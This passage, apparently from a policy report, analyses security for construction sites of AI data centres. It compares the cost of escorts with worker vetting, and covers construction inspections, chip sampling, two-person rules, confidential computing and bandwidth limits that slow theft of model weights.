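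Suppose an escort costs $400 a day, like any other worker, and the alternative is a nuclear-style check for $800. If the site can finish the check before the worker arrives, the length of stay at which the two cost the same is:

days = (*F* × *r*) / *E*

*F* is the fee for the check, *r* the number of workers per escort, and *E* the cost of an escort for a day. A worker who arrives at short notice needs an escort for the first ten working days in any case, while the check is under way, and this adds ten days to the break-even point.

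| Workers per escort | Escort cost per worker per day | Break-even stay, check done in advance | Break-even stay, check done after arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $400 | 2 days | 12 days |
| 5 | $80 | 10 days | 20 days |
| 10 | $40 | 20 days | 30 days |

An escort is cheaper than vetting at any of these ratios for a manufacturer's engineer who comes for a week at short notice, but vetting is far cheaper for a pipefitter who stays nine months. The calculation leaves out rejected applicants and the cost of vetting and training the escorts. It also assumes that an escort gives the same protection when watching ten people as when watching one, which is doubtful.

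Escorts are most useful when a whole crew has to start suddenly. Suppose the 200 electricians who replace an insolvent subcontractor's crew are to work on live equipment. At five workers per escort, 40 escorts could watch them for the ten days their checks take, for $160,000. Leaving the crew idle on full pay would cost $800,000. But the site would need all 40 escorts on Monday morning, and they would have to know enough about electrical work to notice something wrong. They would probably come from other crews, whose work would then fall behind.

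A site that relied on escorts permanently would need far more of them. About 1,250 of the 5,000 builders who need the deep check would be on site at the peak. Assigning one escort to every five would take 250 escorts and cost $25 million a year, or $75 million if the peak lasted three years. Vetting all 5,000 would cost about $27 million in total, even if they were paid while they waited. Escorting all 9,000 workers on site at the peak would take 1,800 escorts, nearly twice the campus's permanent staff.

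The SL5 draft would make escorts scarcer still, because only people at its highest level could escort anyone in a Red Zone. If a site had 100 such people on four shifts, 25 would be on duty at a time. An unvetted crew of 50 would occupy 10 of them at one escort per five workers, and all 25 at one per two. An owner following the draft would have to finish nearly all installation in a hall before it becomes a Red Zone.

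### Checking the work as well as the worker

Some precautions work even if a dangerous person has passed every check. The U.S. government's rules for building secure rooms abroad concentrate these precautions at the points where something could be hidden. Uncleared workers may install a new facility's main utilities while watched by surveillance technicians, who must observe the places where pipes and cables enter and be present when crews fill in trenches. Closing up the walls generally requires Americans with Secret clearances, or Top Secret clearances in countries where the technical threat is higher.

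An AI company could add checks at the same stage of construction without requiring security clearances. Inspectors could compare each ceiling, floor and cabinet with the drawings, photograph it, and then watch a crew close it. A few dozen inspectors could do this for the network rooms and power controls, where a hidden device would matter most. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center also has site managers on projects abroad report anyone who leaves in unusual circumstances, so officials can look for signs of espionage. A campus could keep a similar record at almost no cost and use it to decide which rooms to inspect again.

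Radio monitoring can add to a visual search. Bastille's *How the U.S. Government Can Benefit From Commercial Data Center Security Practices* (2026) recommends listening for unauthorised transmitters during construction and commissioning. Bastille sells radio-monitoring equipment and says Oracle uses it across its AI data centres. The method should find a forgotten wireless router more easily than a device designed to stay silent until much later.

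A government official decides whether a secure government room is ready for use. Under the SL5 draft, the company's own security chief or site security manager would decide whether a hall is ready, and *Open Questions* asks whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance. The doubt is reasonable when each day of delay costs millions of dollars. An outside inspector whose fee doesn't depend on the opening date would help.

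Servers need tests of their own, because a worker on site is only one of the people who could have altered them. Thiergart and colleagues would have companies test a sample of AI chips before accepting them, to confirm, for example, that they reject unauthorised software. How much a sample reveals depends on how many chips are faulty:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips in a large delivery are altered, testing 300 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one, assuming the test always recognises an altered chip. If only one chip in 10,000 is altered, the chance of finding one falls to 3%. Sampling therefore works well against a compromised production line but poorly against someone who tampers with a few selected machines.

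Seals and locked racks help protect those machines between the factory and the hall. Inspectors can tell that somebody has opened the equipment if they check its seal against a record that the installers can't change, but a seal doesn't stop a determined person.

When a task requires two people, an insider has to find an accomplice or deceive a colleague. If 4 of the 36,000 workers were dangerous and the site chose pairs at random, a dangerous worker's partner would also be dangerous only about once in 12,000 pairings. Real pairs are not random, since friends ask to work together and a recruiter may approach both. NIST's guidance, which the SL5 draft reproduces, suggests rotating two-person duties to make collusion harder. Pairing people from different employers would also help, though both need to understand the task.

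### Keeping the weights unreadable

Encryption could make physical access to a server much less useful. In confidential computing, data stay encrypted in memory, and only protected hardware can process them in readable form. NVIDIA describes a system in which a machine receives the key that decrypts the model only after proving that it is running the expected software. A technician who removed a drive would have a copy that nobody could read without the key, and an administrator of the host computer could not simply read its memory.

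The protection is weakest against people who can touch the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial chipmakers' threat models exclude physical attacks, and that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend partly on a separate processor for protection. The draft calls for chips that stay secure even when the rest of the server is compromised. Such features take years to develop because designers have to include them before production begins. Until they are available, encryption can reduce the number of administrators who need deep vetting, but it can't replace vetting for people who open the servers.

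Another defence is to make the weights slow to copy, since the files are so large. Sending a one-terabyte model takes 80 seconds over a connection of 100 gigabits a second, but about 93 days at one megabit a second. The SL5 draft would physically limit the outgoing connection from the systems that hold the weights, so that sending a copy would take a long time even if a thief defeated every other control. The task force has not yet settled on a limit. A narrow connection also hampers training across several sites. It doesn't stop anyone from carrying a drive out of the building, so the drives still need encryption and guards still need to search people at the exit.

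Security specialists seem to rank technical measures like these above personnel checks. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. Confidential computing came fourth in importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights came eighth. Vetting adapted to AI was on the wider agenda but not in the top ten. The experts were considering all of AI security, most of which doesn't involve construction sites, and some of the authors work for companies that sell AI security services. The ranking is still a reason to spend part of the vetting budget on hardware.

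### What the scheme could miss

Under the four-group system, 14,000 power and cooling workers get fairly light checks, although some could do serious damage without entering a server hall. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that power and cooling controls become more important targets when the adversary is a state. An owner could give all 14,000 the nuclear-style check. That would add about $61 million if the workers were paid while they waited, roughly what the campus would lose in two and a half days of delay. It would add about $11 million if all the waits fell between other jobs.

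The value of a fuller check depends on what the owner fears. It may well identify an electrician whom another site dismissed for tampering, and the extra cost is modest for a campus whose customers can't tolerate an outage. But it would do little against an agent with a clean record. For most halls, it seems better to spend the money first on separate cooling loops, locked controls and thorough commissioning tests, which also protect against honest mistakes. An owner who can't separate the systems has a much stronger case for vetting all 14,000 workers.

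The other serious gap is the period before the chips arrive. Someone could hide a device in a wall or cable duct while the hall is an empty shell, months before the deep checks begin. Starting those checks on the first day would bring back most of the cost of vetting everyone and still miss tampering at a factory. IAPS lists cables, cooling equipment and power systems among the things an attacker could alter before installation. Inspection and encryption are better defences because they work the same way whether the device came from a builder or a supplier.

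But they are not complete defences. As at the Moscow embassy, nobody could be sure of having found every device, and a server hall has far more equipment to hide one in. For the few rooms that will hold the weights or their encryption keys, an owner could reasonably start the deep checks before the walls go up. If that meant checking another 500 builders, the number of deep checks would rise from 6,000 to 6,500, still less than a fifth of the workforce.
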